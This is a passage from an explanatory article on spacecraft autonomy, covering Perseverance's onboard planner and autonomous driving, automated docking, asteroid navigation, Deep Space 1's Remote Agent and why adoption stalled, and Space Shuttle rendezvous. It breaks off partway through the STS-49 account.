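# The limits of autonomous spaceflight, and proposals for onboard decisions and human-robot cooperation

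## What does it mean for a spacecraft to run itself?

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to pursue its goals without outside control. In 1980, a NASA study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan foresaw a critical role for autonomous systems in exploring planetary surfaces, as Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe note in *Autonomy for Space Robots* (2021). Spacecraft have since docked, landed and planned some of their own daily activities without help from Earth. Most missions still depend on people on the ground to study the data a spacecraft sends back, judge its situation and choose its next actions, an arrangement engineers call "ground in the loop".

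### Autonomy and automation

NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals "while operating independently of external control". The agency uses "system" to include people, procedures and facilities as well as hardware and software, and its *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) allows any combination of humans and machines to count as an autonomous system. A crew and its ship on the way to Mars form a single system, with mission control outside it. If they can steer, keep the crew alive and get home without radio contact, they are autonomous from Earth, even if the astronauts operate every control by hand.

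Safety rules for crewed flight use the word in this sense. Bayt (2024), in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, sets out NASA's requirement that a deep-space vehicle keep its vital functions going without communication from Earth or live support from mission control. A function is vital if its loss could kill or permanently disable a crew member. The requirement allows some leeway for slow-developing hazards when the crew has another ship to go home in. *HR-39*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, adds that the vehicle must be able to put itself into a safe condition without anyone's help, since the crew may be absent or incapacitated.

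Automation means carrying out prescribed steps without any onboard judgement of the situation. A probe running a list of timed commands from Earth will fire its thruster at 14:05 if the list gives that time, even if it has drifted round to face the wrong way. The probe is automated but has little autonomy. Automation concerns whether a machine or a person does the work, while autonomy concerns whether control comes from inside or outside the system. A crew flying by hand behind the Moon therefore has autonomy with little automation. NASA's taxonomy treats artificial intelligence separately, as a set of methods that an autonomous system may or may not use.

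### Who perceives, who decides, who acts

Nesnas and colleagues, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, describe an autonomous system as a loop. The system receives goals from outside. It perceives its surroundings and its own condition, decides what to do and acts, and the action changes what it perceives next. They consider only robotic spacecraft, so in their account the goals always come from ground control.

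Nesnas and colleagues found that present spacecraft work largely in the last part of that loop, acting. The spacecraft takes measurements and does some rudimentary signal processing, but people on Earth do most of the perceiving and nearly all the deciding. For example, a rover's camera can record a dark patch ahead, but usually a person in California recognises it as loose sand and plans a way round it. Mission teams hand perception and decision to the spacecraft in limited cases, when no alternative exists, as in the last minutes of a landing on Mars.

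### One command cycle

The Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021, shows how engineers and a spacecraft divide the work in practice. Each cycle begins when the rover radios home telemetry, its measurements and images, which engineers in "downlink" roles use to work out what it did and what state it is in. Others in "uplink" roles then write the next command sequences. For a drive, they study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). After checking the plan, they transmit it through the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas, and the rover carries it out. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robotics teams alone write hundreds or thousands of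 commands for nearly every sol, or Martian day. By January 2025, the daily planning shift averaged 6.5 hours, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025).

The Perseverance rover measures its own wheel slip and stops if the slip exceeds a limit, but people on Earth decide how much slip is tolerable. Verma and colleagues describe onboard software that checks for dozens of faults eight times a second while the rover moves. In September 2022, on sol 548, the rover stopped at a sand ripple 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive because its wheels were slipping by 65.5% and the planners had set a limit of 60%. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with far less trouble. The team on Earth examined the data, raised the limit to 90% and tried again on sol 551, when a different limit, on average slip over a distance, stopped the rover a second time. After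 the team revised all the slip settings, the rover crossed the ripple on sol 555, a week after it first stopped, and drove 237 metres.

In December 2025, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, took over the planning of two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, from people. It analysed orbital images and slope data and set the waypoints. JPL reported that engineers ran the resulting commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. Planning a drive with AI does not necessarily make it more autonomous, because the planning still took place on Earth rather than on Mars.

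### The signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second, so the shortest possible delay is a matter of division:

one-way delay = distance ÷ speed of light

NASA analysts apply the same formula in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, using the straight-line distance between Earth and the spacecraft or planet. The distances to Mars and Jupiter change as the planets orbit the Sun.

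| Destination | Distance from Earth | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, average | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, closest | about 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | about 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Jupiter, closest | about 588 million km | 33 minutes | 65 minutes |
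| Jupiter, farthest | about 968 million km | 54 minutes | 108 minutes |

These are lower bounds, because relays and ground equipment add more delay. Crews on the coming Artemis missions to the Moon can expect round-trip signal delays of roughly 5 to 14 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds on Apollo.

Signal delay rules out steering a Mars rover by joystick, but most of the waiting has other causes. A signal's round trip to Mars takes 25 minutes on average, while the planning shift takes more than six hours, and the antennas and relay orbiters are available only at certain times. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that 384 plans covered 656 sols of Perseverance's work up to September 2025, or one new plan every 1.7 sols. How long a spacecraft must manage alone depends on this whole cycle, and its length is a large part of the argument for moving decisions onboard.

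### One function or the whole spacecraft

Engineers distinguish autonomy within one function from autonomy across the spacecraft. Function-level autonomy covers a bounded job such as docking, landing or driving round rocks, usually with control loops built for that job. The Perseverance rover's driving software, for example, evaluated the terrain for 88% of the distance driven up to October 2022, compared with 7% on earlier NASA rovers. But that software does not decide whether driving is the best use of the day's battery charge.

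System-level autonomy means managing power, heat, communication, movement and science together. Since October 2023 Perseverance has carried a planner that does some of this. The rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies, so it has to nap during the day. Its motors and instruments need warming before use, which takes longer in the morning cold. Mission staff on Earth cannot predict temperatures or task lengths exactly, so they used to pad every estimate, which left the rover idle and energy unused. The onboard planner works from the actual battery charge and temperatures. It reschedules when the rover wakes and when a task fails or ends noticeably early or late, then fits the naps and heating around the new schedule.

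Scientists can also mark an observation as optional, so that it runs only if time and energy are left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities. This modest gain comes from balancing energy against science, which people on Earth could previously do only by guessing in advance.

### A range, with no sharp line

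Nesnas and colleagues describe spacecraft autonomy as a range. At the low end, a spacecraft follows a timed sequence and stops for human input when something unplanned happens. Higher levels add conditional commands, awareness of its own state, onboard planning and responses to unforeseen events, with learning from experience near the high end.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) cites a six-level scale of spacecraft autonomy that runs from manual operation through automatic alerts, two grades of reasoning on the ground and reasoning aboard to a fully "thinking" spacecraft. It also describes a framework that scores four functions separately from 1 to 10: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate scores suit real missions better because a single number would hide the fact that Perseverance's driving is largely autonomous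 but its route planning mostly is not.

A spacecraft's position on the range can also change while its hardware stays the same. The Perseverance team first let the onboard planner start activities early or let them run long, but kept them in the order fixed on Earth. Later the team allowed it to reorder activities and include optional ones. Throughout, Waldram records, the team assured its scientists that they still controlled the plan's content and when each activity could happen. As the planner gained autonomy, people went from setting exact timings to setting goals and limits.

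### Meeting another spacecraft

Rendezvous is the series of manoeuvres that brings one spacecraft, the chaser, near another, the target, in orbit. Proximity operations are the manoeuvres at close range, including the final approach, docking, undocking and departure. According to Bayt, they begin when the vehicles are near enough to affect each other, with no fixed distance. A 10-metre error in the estimated position hardly matters when the vehicles are 10 kilometres apart, but at 20 metres it is half the distance between them.

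The chaser therefore needs a good running estimate of where it is and how fast it is moving relative to the target. No sensor supplies this perfectly, so a program called a navigation filter combines two imperfect sources: a prediction from the laws of motion, and the latest sensor reading. The most common type is the Kalman filter. In its simplest form, with one quantity to estimate, it works like this:

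new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P ÷ (P + R)

P and R are the uncertainties of the prediction and the sensor, expressed as variances (the squares of their typical errors). Suppose a chaser was 100 metres away ten seconds ago and closing at 0.1 metres per second. The filter predicts a range of 99 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. A laser rangefinder with a typical error of 1 metre reads 97. Then K is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 99 + 0.8 × (97 − 99) = 97.4 metres. The estimate is closer to the laser reading because the laser is more precise than the prediction. The estimate's typical error is about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either source. The filter then predicts forward from 97.4 and repeats the process. A flight version does this for position and velocity in three dimensions at once.

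The result depends on accurate values of P and R. If P is too small, K falls towards zero and the filter gives almost no weight to a good sensor. If R is too small, a faulty sensor makes the estimate wrong, and the software steers by the wrong position with no indication that it is uncertain.

### When something breaks

Fault protection is the onboard logic that detects a failure and starts a prepared response. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes how the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built it from if-then rules. The software checks each rule against telemetry at regular intervals. A rule might test whether a motion sensor is drawing more than 14 watts. The software issues a command only after the test is true a set number of times, so that one bad reading doesn't trigger a response.

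The laboratory's ACE solar observatory, launched in 1997, had 64 such rules, and the CONTOUR comet probe, launched in 2002, had 259. MESSENGER, launched to Mercury in 2004, had 208, but they were so much more intricate that Cancro rated the set about 3.5 times as complex as CONTOUR's. Each rule was easy to read, but the interactions among hundreds of them were hard to understand and slow to test.

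For most of spaceflight's history, spacecraft have been designed to respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode, a minimal state that preserves power and contact with Earth. The spacecraft typically shuts off instruments, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for commands. Engineers on the ground then find the cause and plan the recovery, often over a poor connection. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) cites Galileo and Deep Space 1 as probes whose data rates dropped substantially during an anomaly.

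Safe mode works when a spacecraft can safely wait, as it usually can during the long cruise between planets. It cannot safely wait during a landing. Nesnas and colleagues note that mission teams often disable or restrict fault protection in such critical phases because they fear that an unexpected response would itself endanger the mission. Waiting is also dangerous close to another spacecraft. A chaser that shuts down 20 metres from its target while closing at 10 centimetres per second will reach it in about 200 seconds, so rendezvous planners also prepare abort trajectories, which carry the chaser clear of the target after a failure.

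## What have spacecraft done without help from the ground?

Spacecraft have done narrow jobs on their own for decades, but they have rarely run most of their functions at once, and when they have, it has usually been for hours or days. Judging these feats requires knowing how many functions the software controlled and for how long. In every case, people had also provided something beforehand, such as a map, a target or a list of permitted actions.

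### Docking with a space station

Automated docking began in October 1967, when two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, linked up in orbit. Russia still relies on it to supply and crew the International Space Station. In its Kurs system, antennas on the two vehicles exchange radio signals, which the approaching spacecraft uses to calculate its distance, closing speed and direction. The onboard computer then decides when to fire the thrusters and for how long. Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question*, written soon after the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, describes Soyuz capsules and Progress cargo ships that flew from the launch pad to the docking port with no human action when Kurs worked as planned, "which is most of the time". A Soyuz crew only had to open the hatch, though they could take manual control in an emergency.

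The European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship that flew five times between 2008 and 2014, docked with the International Space Station by itself. It compared satellite-navigation readings from the two vehicles, then at closer range used videometers, optical instruments that measure the distance and angle to reflectors on the station. Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle and the first version of SpaceX's Dragon flew themselves to within reach of the station's robotic arm, but an astronaut had to use the arm to catch them.

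The current Dragon, which has carried crews since 2020, docks by itself, and the astronauts normally watch the approach on screens, ready to take over. Boeing designed its CST-100 capsule, now called Starliner, to dock by itself too. In the design Smithsonian magazine describes, the capsule switches on cameras and a laser rangefinder about 32 kilometres from the station's estimated position, and its computer compares the pictures with a stored three-dimensional model of the station. Boeing developed this system from the one on Orbital Express, a 2007 satellite-servicing demonstration.

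People have made the station an easy target. It holds a steady attitude, carries matching radio equipment or reflectors, and has a shape that engineers know exactly. Mission planners choose the port and the approach path, and controllers or crew can call the approach off. Within those limits, the software makes every thruster decision over the last hours of the flight, and it does so reliably largely because approaches vary little.

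### Steering towards asteroids and comets

An asteroid has no reflectors or radio beacon, so a spacecraft must find it with its own sensors, usually a camera. The table lists the main cases, most of them from the review by Nesnas and colleagues.

| Spacecraft | Year | What it did alone | For how long or how far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | 1999 | Navigated during its cruise; flew past an asteroid | 3 months; 30 minutes |
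| Deep Impact | 2005 | Steered an impactor into a comet | Last 2 hours |
| Hayabusa | 2005 | Descended towards an asteroid's surface | Last 50 metres |
| Hayabusa2 | 2019 | Controlled its sideways motion while descending | Last 50 metres |
| OSIRIS-REx | 2020 | Navigated by landmarks to touch an asteroid | Final descent |
| Double Asteroid Redirection Test | 2022 | Picked out a small asteroid and steered into it | Last 4 hours |

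Deep Space 1 and Deep Impact both used AutoNav, a JPL program that works in a loop. It finds the target in a camera image, updates its estimate of the spacecraft's path relative to the target, and commands a small engine firing to correct the path. The size of the correction depends on how early it comes:

sideways speed change = expected miss distance ÷ time left

A spacecraft closing on a comet at 10 kilometres per second, on course to miss by 7.2 kilometres, can correct the error with a sideways push of 1 metre per second if it acts two hours before arrival. Ten minutes before arrival, it needs a push of 12 metres per second. An early correction needs less propellant but relies on a poor estimate, because a small error in a measured angle means a large error in position when the target is far away. The spacecraft therefore has to keep looking and correcting almost until it arrives. Deep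 Impact's impactor was more than seven light-minutes from Earth, so sending each picture home and waiting for an answer would have taken a quarter of an hour in signal travel time alone.

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, which NASA crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos to change its orbit, was much closer to home. Its signals took less than 40 seconds to reach Earth. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid, and the spacecraft's camera could tell the two apart only in about the last hour, while closing at 6 kilometres per second. The software steered by the larger asteroid first and then switched to the smaller one. Mission staff had already put the spacecraft on a course that led close to the pair. (NASA had used the initials DART before, for a 2005 rendezvous demonstration that hit its target by accident.)

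Touching an asteroid gently takes more knowledge of its surface than crashing into it. Below 100 metres, Hayabusa used laser range measurements to adjust its height and tilt. For Hayabusa2, controllers on Earth managed the approach along the line of sight, while the spacecraft managed its own sideways motion. OSIRIS-REx worked out its position during descent by matching natural features in its camera images against pictures generated from a detailed model of the asteroid Bennu. People on Earth had built the model from earlier observations. The spacecraft would have backed away by itself if it had predicted a touchdown in an area the team had marked as hazardous. The team watched the descent from Earth but could not have reacted in time to steer the spacecraft.

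Even so, the model covered only what the team could see from above. The sampling arm sank about 50 centimetres into Bennu, far deeper than expected. Nesnas and colleagues count only five missions up to 2021 that had tried to operate near a small body for an extended period, and they note that Hayabusa and Hayabusa2 operated largely with ground controllers involved in decisions. The short periods of independence followed weeks or months of preparation on Earth.

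### Landing and driving

Every landing on Mars has to be autonomous, because the descent is over before a signal could reach Earth and return. The atmosphere is thick enough to heat a spacecraft severely but too thin to slow it down fully, so a lander must switch from heat shield to parachute to rockets at the right moments. Much of this follows a prepared sequence in which sensor readings trigger each step, but engineers have gradually let the software decide more. During the two Mars Exploration Rover landings in 2004, the software estimated sideways drift from descent images and could correct it if wind was pushing the lander too fast. In 2021, Perseverance compared its descent images with a map made from orbit and chose a safe landing spot within reach.

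In January 2019, China's Chang'e 4 also guided its own descent, landing on the far side of the Moon. It used terrain matching and hazard avoidance, without the radio tracking that normally helps fix a spacecraft's position.

These landers relied heavily on data from earlier missions. Engineers tested the landing software on models built from previous spacecraft's measurements of the Martian atmosphere and surface. Nesnas and colleagues contrast this with Europa, Jupiter's icy moon, where the best images available in 2021 showed nothing smaller than about 6 metres across, so a boulder the size of a car would not appear on a map made from them.

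Once on the ground, a rover can stop and wait, so engineers have been able to hand over driving gradually. In 1997, Sojourner, the first Mars rover, projected laser stripes onto the ground ahead and used a camera to spot rocks it could not cross. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used pairs of cameras to measure the terrain in three dimensions. Their software divided the ground into a grid and scored each patch for slope, steps and roughness. Opportunity once covered 200 metres in a weekend drive lasting several Martian days, and rovers have crossed ground that planners could not see in the images sent to Earth.

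Perseverance's software also checks the path that each wheel would follow. Calculating exactly how the rover's jointed suspension would settle on every rock takes too long, so the software uses a cautious approximation that may reject a safe path but should not accept a dangerous one. The software combines this local view with a wider map made from orbital images and the rover's own earlier observations. By 11 December 2025 the rover had covered 42.3 kilometres in commanded drives, more than 90% of it autonomously, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026). JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover passed Opportunity's off-world distance record on 11 October 2026, with a total of over 45 kilometres.

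People still mark waypoints, and they sometimes confine the rover to a corridor or keep it out of certain areas. While driving, the rover can therefore largely choose its own path over the next few metres, but people largely determine where it will be next month.

### Choosing what to observe

Some spacecraft also choose what to observe again. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, analysed its own images for changes such as eruptions, floods and breaking ice, and scheduled further observations. It could also detect clouds and avoid wasting images on them. In 2004 the software detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and took a follow-up image of the eruption without a request from the ground. *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) reports that NASA adopted the system for operational use after its trial and had kept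 it running since 2003.

On Mars, a 2007 update let Spirit and Opportunity search sets of sky images for clouds and dust devils and send only the interesting ones to Earth. Opportunity could later select rocks by shape and colour and photograph them more closely. Scientists specified in advance which features the software should look for, and a wrong choice wasted only one picture or a little transmission time. That so little was lost helps explain why observation software stayed in use for years, while software that controlled a whole spacecraft did not.

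### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA gave control of the whole Deep Space 1 spacecraft to Remote Agent, a program built by JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center, as the spacecraft travelled through the solar system. People gave the program goals instead of a timed list of commands, and its three modules turned those goals into actions.

- The planner worked out which activities would achieve the goals, and put them in an order that respected limits on time, power and other resources.
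- The executive carried out the plan. It waited for events as well as clock times, so that it could start a step when the previous one had really finished, and it made smaller decisions along the way.
- The fault diagnosis module compared sensor readings with a model of how each part should behave. It inferred what state the spacecraft was in and, if something had failed, chose a recovery.

Suppose the executive commands a camera to switch off, but a sensor shows that the camera is still drawing power. A conventional spacecraft needs a prepared rule for that combination. Remote Agent's diagnosis module could infer from its model that the switch had probably stuck and recommend trying again. If that failed, the planner could make a new plan in which the camera stayed on and used some of the power. Engineers had to describe how the switch worked, but they did not have to foresee every situation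 in which its failure would matter. They also hoped to reuse the descriptions on other spacecraft.

This flexibility made it harder to predict the exact sequence of commands, such as which valve would open at which second. But Doyle, a manager of autonomy research at JPL, argued in 1997 that it made the mission's outcome more predictable. The spacecraft was more likely to achieve its goals, he reasoned, because a traditional sequence could fail as soon as conditions differed from the forecast. When that happens, a traditional spacecraft stops its mission and waits in safe mode.

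Remote Agent planned and carried out activities on Deep Space 1 and handled simulated and real failures. Frost reports that it had full control for 29 hours, while Nesnas and colleagues describe one experiment of two days and another of five consecutive days. In both accounts, people resumed control of the spacecraft within about a week.

About a day into the experiment's first run, the executive stopped issuing commands because two of its processes were each waiting for the other to act, a fault called a deadlock. The command to shut down the ion engine never came, and controllers suspended the test when they noticed the engine was still running. The deadlock could occur only if two processes reached a certain point in the wrong order within a tiny interval, and it had not appeared in ground tests. The team judged a repeat so unlikely that it left the software unchanged, and it completed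 its objectives in a shorter run a few days later.

Remote Agent was designed to diagnose a broken switch or thruster, but its diagnosis module did not monitor the executive for this kind of fault. People on the ground, whose work the software was supposed to take over, had to find it. They had plenty of time because the spacecraft was not close to anything it could hit. A similar freeze during a landing or a close approach could have ended the mission.

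### Why few missions followed

Remote Agent's developers expected more spacecraft autonomy to follow. In 1997 Doyle cited a study estimating that autonomy could cut the cost of operating future JPL missions by as much as 60%. The study put the possible savings on commanding alone at $14 million a year for a mission that mapped a planet from orbit and $30 million a year for one that toured several moons. Doyle expected spacecraft to have demonstrated basic control of their own planning, manoeuvres and faults by 2000. He thought that by 2005 a good part of the information they sent home would be material the onboard software had selected as interesting. NASA planned to test more of Remote Agent's abilities on another probe, Deep Space 3, but the mission never flew.

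By 2011 Frost, an engineer at Ames, was asking why autonomous systems had not spread. He and his colleagues had believed they would soon be "pervasive", and he wrote that every one that had flown had been successful. That claim is too generous, since it leaves out the Remote Agent deadlock and is hard to reconcile with the DART collision of 2005. But he was right that poor results in flight were not the main obstacle, and his explanation has more to do with how managers weigh risk.

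A project manager wants to know whether the software will prevent more failures than it causes, but this is hard to determine before flight, particularly when the software's behaviour depends on conditions during flight. The manager can see the cost of writing and testing the code, whereas the benefits depend on failures that may never happen and on staff who may not be needed years later. Doyle anticipated this problem. He warned that savings in operations would not persuade anyone if extra software costs cancelled them out, and that the investment would be worthwhile only if several missions shared the development. Spacecraft are often built one at a time, for different jobs, and the first project to adopt a new system pays for development that later projects can use.

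Frost also pointed out that NASA's New Millennium Program had launched Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 to test new technology, but the agency had no long-term plan at the time to keep flying autonomy experiments. The software therefore could not build up the flight record that cautious managers wanted before adopting it for regular use. Nesnas and colleagues describe a similar cycle ten years later. Teams competing for mission funding must keep within a fixed budget, which favours equipment that has flown before, and they design missions around what existing operations can do. The resulting missions rarely need more autonomy, so few people ask for it.

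Some of the reluctance was reasonable. Frost himself thought that a short period of autonomy could be worse than none. If people have to step in halfway, they must first work out what state the spacecraft is in, how it got there and what to do about it. A 29-hour demonstration could prove that the software worked, but it could not show the staff savings that had justified the idea, since those would come only after months without anyone stepping in.

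### How Perseverance reschedules its day

The On Board Planner, which JPL started developing in 2016, took over the Perseverance rover's daily schedule on 5 October 2023. It is the closest thing to a long test of onboard decision-making on another planet. Before the change, engineers on Earth fixed the time and order of activities and checked that the plan respected the rover's limits. They now send those limits up with the plan, and the rover applies them itself.

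The planner recalculates the schedule when the rover wakes, when a task departs from the schedule, when a new plan starts, and on a timer about once an hour while the rover is awake. It then places the remaining activities one by one, checking that there is enough time and energy for each and adding any heating it needs.

If an imaging session scheduled for an hour finishes in 40 minutes, the old method would leave the rover idle but awake, using power for the remaining 20. The planner can instead start the next activity early, if the team has allowed it to move, or let the rover sleep. If the next activity is a drive, waiting until later in the morning, when it is warmer, may also reduce the heating the wheel motors need. Two activities that use equipment in the same heated zone can share one warm-up to save power.

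The rover's computer has little time for planning, so the designers kept the method simple. Once the planner has placed an activity, it does not move that activity to make room for another. It may therefore miss a better schedule, and mission staff have to bear in mind the order in which it considers activities. In Chien's formula for the amount of calculation, the fastest-growing term rises with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities can multiply that part of the work by up to eight if the number of heating periods stays the same. The team also proved that the calculation always ends. To ensure this, they replaced the repeated approximation of heating times with a lookup table.

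Planning still takes time, and the rover cannot stop while it happens. The planner therefore leaves activities due to start within a fixed period where they are and arranges the rest. If it finishes early, a separate function can pull the next activity forward. The team also tried a version that predicted how long each calculation would take and adjusted the period to match. It worked, but the engineers decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

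Because the planner can move activities, a plan can go wrong in new ways that people have to anticipate. If a set of photographs runs long, it can delay the drive that follows, perhaps past the drive's latest allowed start time. If the drive matters more, the staff set a cut-off for the photographs. They still have to think ahead about delays, but can now concentrate on the few that would do real damage.

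JPL introduced the planner gradually. Engineers converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars into the new format and ran them as tests. They rehearsed with the rover's twin on Earth, and more than 150 staff completed a training course. Between May and July 2023, the planner ran basic activities on Perseverance itself in three short trials.

By December 2025, the onboard planner had run for more than 700 sols and carried out over 12,000 activities, revising the schedule an average of 16 times a day, Chien reports. It was in use in July 2024 when the rover drilled Sapphire Canyon, a rock sample with possible signs of ancient life. Faults have never forced the team to go back to schedules fixed on Earth. Chien records the team doing so only for solar conjunction, the weeks when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and interrupts radio contact.

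### How much more the rover gets done

Perseverance's autonomous planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to research reported in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). If that gain held over the planner's first 700 sols, it would equal about 70 extra sols of science. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) also report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover spends significantly less time idle.

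The natural baseline for such a figure is the method the mission used until October 2023, in which planners on Earth fixed the start times. Perseverance cannot repeat the same sol under both methods, so the comparison gives a reasonable estimate rather than the result of a controlled trial. Comparing sols before and after the change also compares different terrain and seasons, and a team that had gained more experience. Simulating the old method on recent sols avoids that problem, but the result depends on how cautious the simulated human planners are.

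The size of the gain is plausible because it fits what is known about its causes. Chien's informal count of optional activities had already suggested a somewhat smaller gain. He considers the time saved on recharging more valuable, which such a count doesn't measure. Under the old method, the rover sometimes had to spend a whole sol recharging before its next important task. With the planner, it often ends the day with more energy left, so the team can skip some of those sols and finish a scientific campaign sooner.

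Some of the improvement is in quality, which productivity figures don't measure. SHERLOC, an instrument that searches rocks for organic compounds, works best within a certain temperature range. Operators on Earth used to start its heater early to be safe, so the instrument was often too warm when it took measurements. The onboard planner can start the heater later if the morning is warmer than forecast, or start the observation sooner if the warm-up ends early.

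The gain of around 10% from Perseverance's planner is useful, though far below the 60% cut in costs that Doyle mentioned in 1997. The two figures measure different things. The planner lets the same rover do more science, but it was never meant to replace most of its operators, and so far a large team on Earth still writes the rover's plans.

### A flight without commands

Wall (2026), in *Without a single command from the ground*, reported in September 2026 that AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027. After separating from the rocket, it would complete its entire mission with no commands from Earth, which the company says no mission has done before. In early December 2026 this is still a plan. AstroForge's previous probe, Odin, lost contact with Earth soon after its launch in February 2025.

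A spacecraft can operate without commands from the ground and still make few or no decisions of its own. Sputnik, the first satellite, received no commands in 1957, and according to Smithsonian magazine it had no means of changing its course. Galileo at Jupiter and Cassini at Saturn could run for up to 14 days between scheduled contacts, and could recognise some failures and recover from them. But they mostly followed sequences that people had written in advance, which was possible because the motion of a spacecraft in orbit is easy to predict.

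Autonomy-1 will be a significant test if it has to respond to events its designers could not predict. The company will learn more if the engine underperforms or a sensor fails and the spacecraft makes a new plan than if everything goes to schedule. The length of the mission and the difficulty of its task will also matter, because they affect how likely such events are.

### What no mission has done

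Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues wrote in *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (January 2024) that they knew of no spacecraft that had shown end-to-end autonomy in deep space for extended parts of a mission while interacting with its surroundings in complex ways. Each of these conditions rules out some of the successes above. Remote Agent controlled most of a spacecraft, but only briefly and in empty space. Earth Observing-1 chose its own observations for years, but in Earth orbit, where contact is frequent and there are few obstacles.

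The Perseverance rover comes closest to working without help from the ground. For years it has managed its own energy, heating, sleep and driving on rough terrain. But people choose its destinations and scientific work, and when a wheel slips too much, it stops and waits for them to decide what to do. In 2022 it waited for a week at a sand ripple.

Nesnas and colleagues have proposed sending a spacecraft weighing less than 180 kilograms to a near-Earth asteroid that no spacecraft has visited. During the approach, it would work out the asteroid's rotation, shape and gravity on its own. It would then choose a landing site, land, and hop or tumble to other places on the surface. People would set the goals and monitor progress. The asteroid's weak gravity would let the spacecraft break off a landing and try again, and because the mission would cost less than a large probe, NASA could accept a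 higher risk of failure.

The work is at an early stage. Agia and colleagues simulated a small spacecraft based on this idea, with software that prioritized recharging the batteries, then correcting course, then sending data to Earth. The simulation covered only the cruise and approach, with no equipment failures. It also gave the software the true positions of the spacecraft and the asteroid, which the software would have to estimate on a real flight.

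## What went wrong in Space Shuttle rendezvous, and who put it right?

NASA's Space Shuttle met other spacecraft in orbit from 1984 until its retirement in 2011, always with a crew aboard and a large team on the ground. When something failed, people usually had time to investigate, and they kept detailed records. In *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions*, Goodman (2007) examined seven incidents between 1984 and 1998, none of which threatened flight safety. Five involved rendezvous, one involved a slow turn of the Shuttle, and one involved a navigation receiver. Goodman worked for United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran much of the Shuttle's operations, and helped investigate some of the failures.

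### How people and software shared the work

During a Shuttle rendezvous, control passed from the ground to the onboard computers and finally to the crew, who flew manually. At first, Mission Control in Houston tracked both spacecraft and calculated the engine firings, or burns, that would bring the Shuttle to within about 74 kilometres of its target. This stage lasted from a few hours to several days, according to Goodman and Brazzel (2009) in *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles*. Mission Control did this work because it had better position estimates and the Shuttle's computers had little spare capacity.

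Once the Shuttle's sensors could detect the target, the onboard software took over the calculations. A star tracker measured the target's direction, and a radar measured its direction, distance and closing speed. A navigation filter combined these readings. The software then calculated a correcting burn (NCC) and a "transition initiation" burn (Ti), which put the Shuttle on a path to meet the target. Up to four smaller corrections followed. The crew set up much of this by hand, following printed procedures.

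From about 600 metres out, the crew flew the Shuttle by hand, adjusting its path almost continuously. They looked through the windows and at camera screens, and some of their aids were very simple. Goodman and Brazzel describe plastic overlays for judging distance from a television picture, and a timer for working out closing speed.

Mission Control kept checking throughout. NASA's *Rendezvous GPO Console Handbook* (2005) lists the duties of each person on the rendezvous team. One simulated the onboard calculation in advance so that the team would recognise an unreasonable answer. Another watched the sensors and advised the team leader which readings the filter should accept or ignore. A third followed the crew's progress through the checklist, and the leader combined their advice for the flight director.

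The onboard burn calculation, known as Lambert targeting, started from where the Shuttle would be at the time of the burn, where it should be later, and how long the trip should take. From these it found the velocity that would carry the Shuttle from one point to the other:

burn = velocity needed − velocity the Shuttle would have without the burn

No simple formula gives the velocity needed. The software had to guess, check how far the result was from the target, and improve the guess until the answer settled, or "converged", as engineers say.

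### STS-49: the calculation that would not settle

In March 1990 a Titan rocket left the communications satellite INTELSAT VI stranded in a low orbit. In May 1992 NASA sent the Shuttle Endeavour on its first flight, STS-49, to catch the satellite and fit it with a new rocket motor. An astronaut on the end of the Shuttle's robotic arm was to hold a bar against the satellite until the bar's latches closed. The latches failed to close on the fourth day of the flight and again on the fifth, and the attempts disturbed the satellite's spin.

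On the sixth day the crew and the ground team agreed on an unplanned method in which three astronauts would stand in the open payload bay and grab the satellite with their gloved hands. No one had done a three-person spacewalk before. Astronauts in Houston rehearsed it in a water tank, and engineers looked for safe places to grip the satellite.

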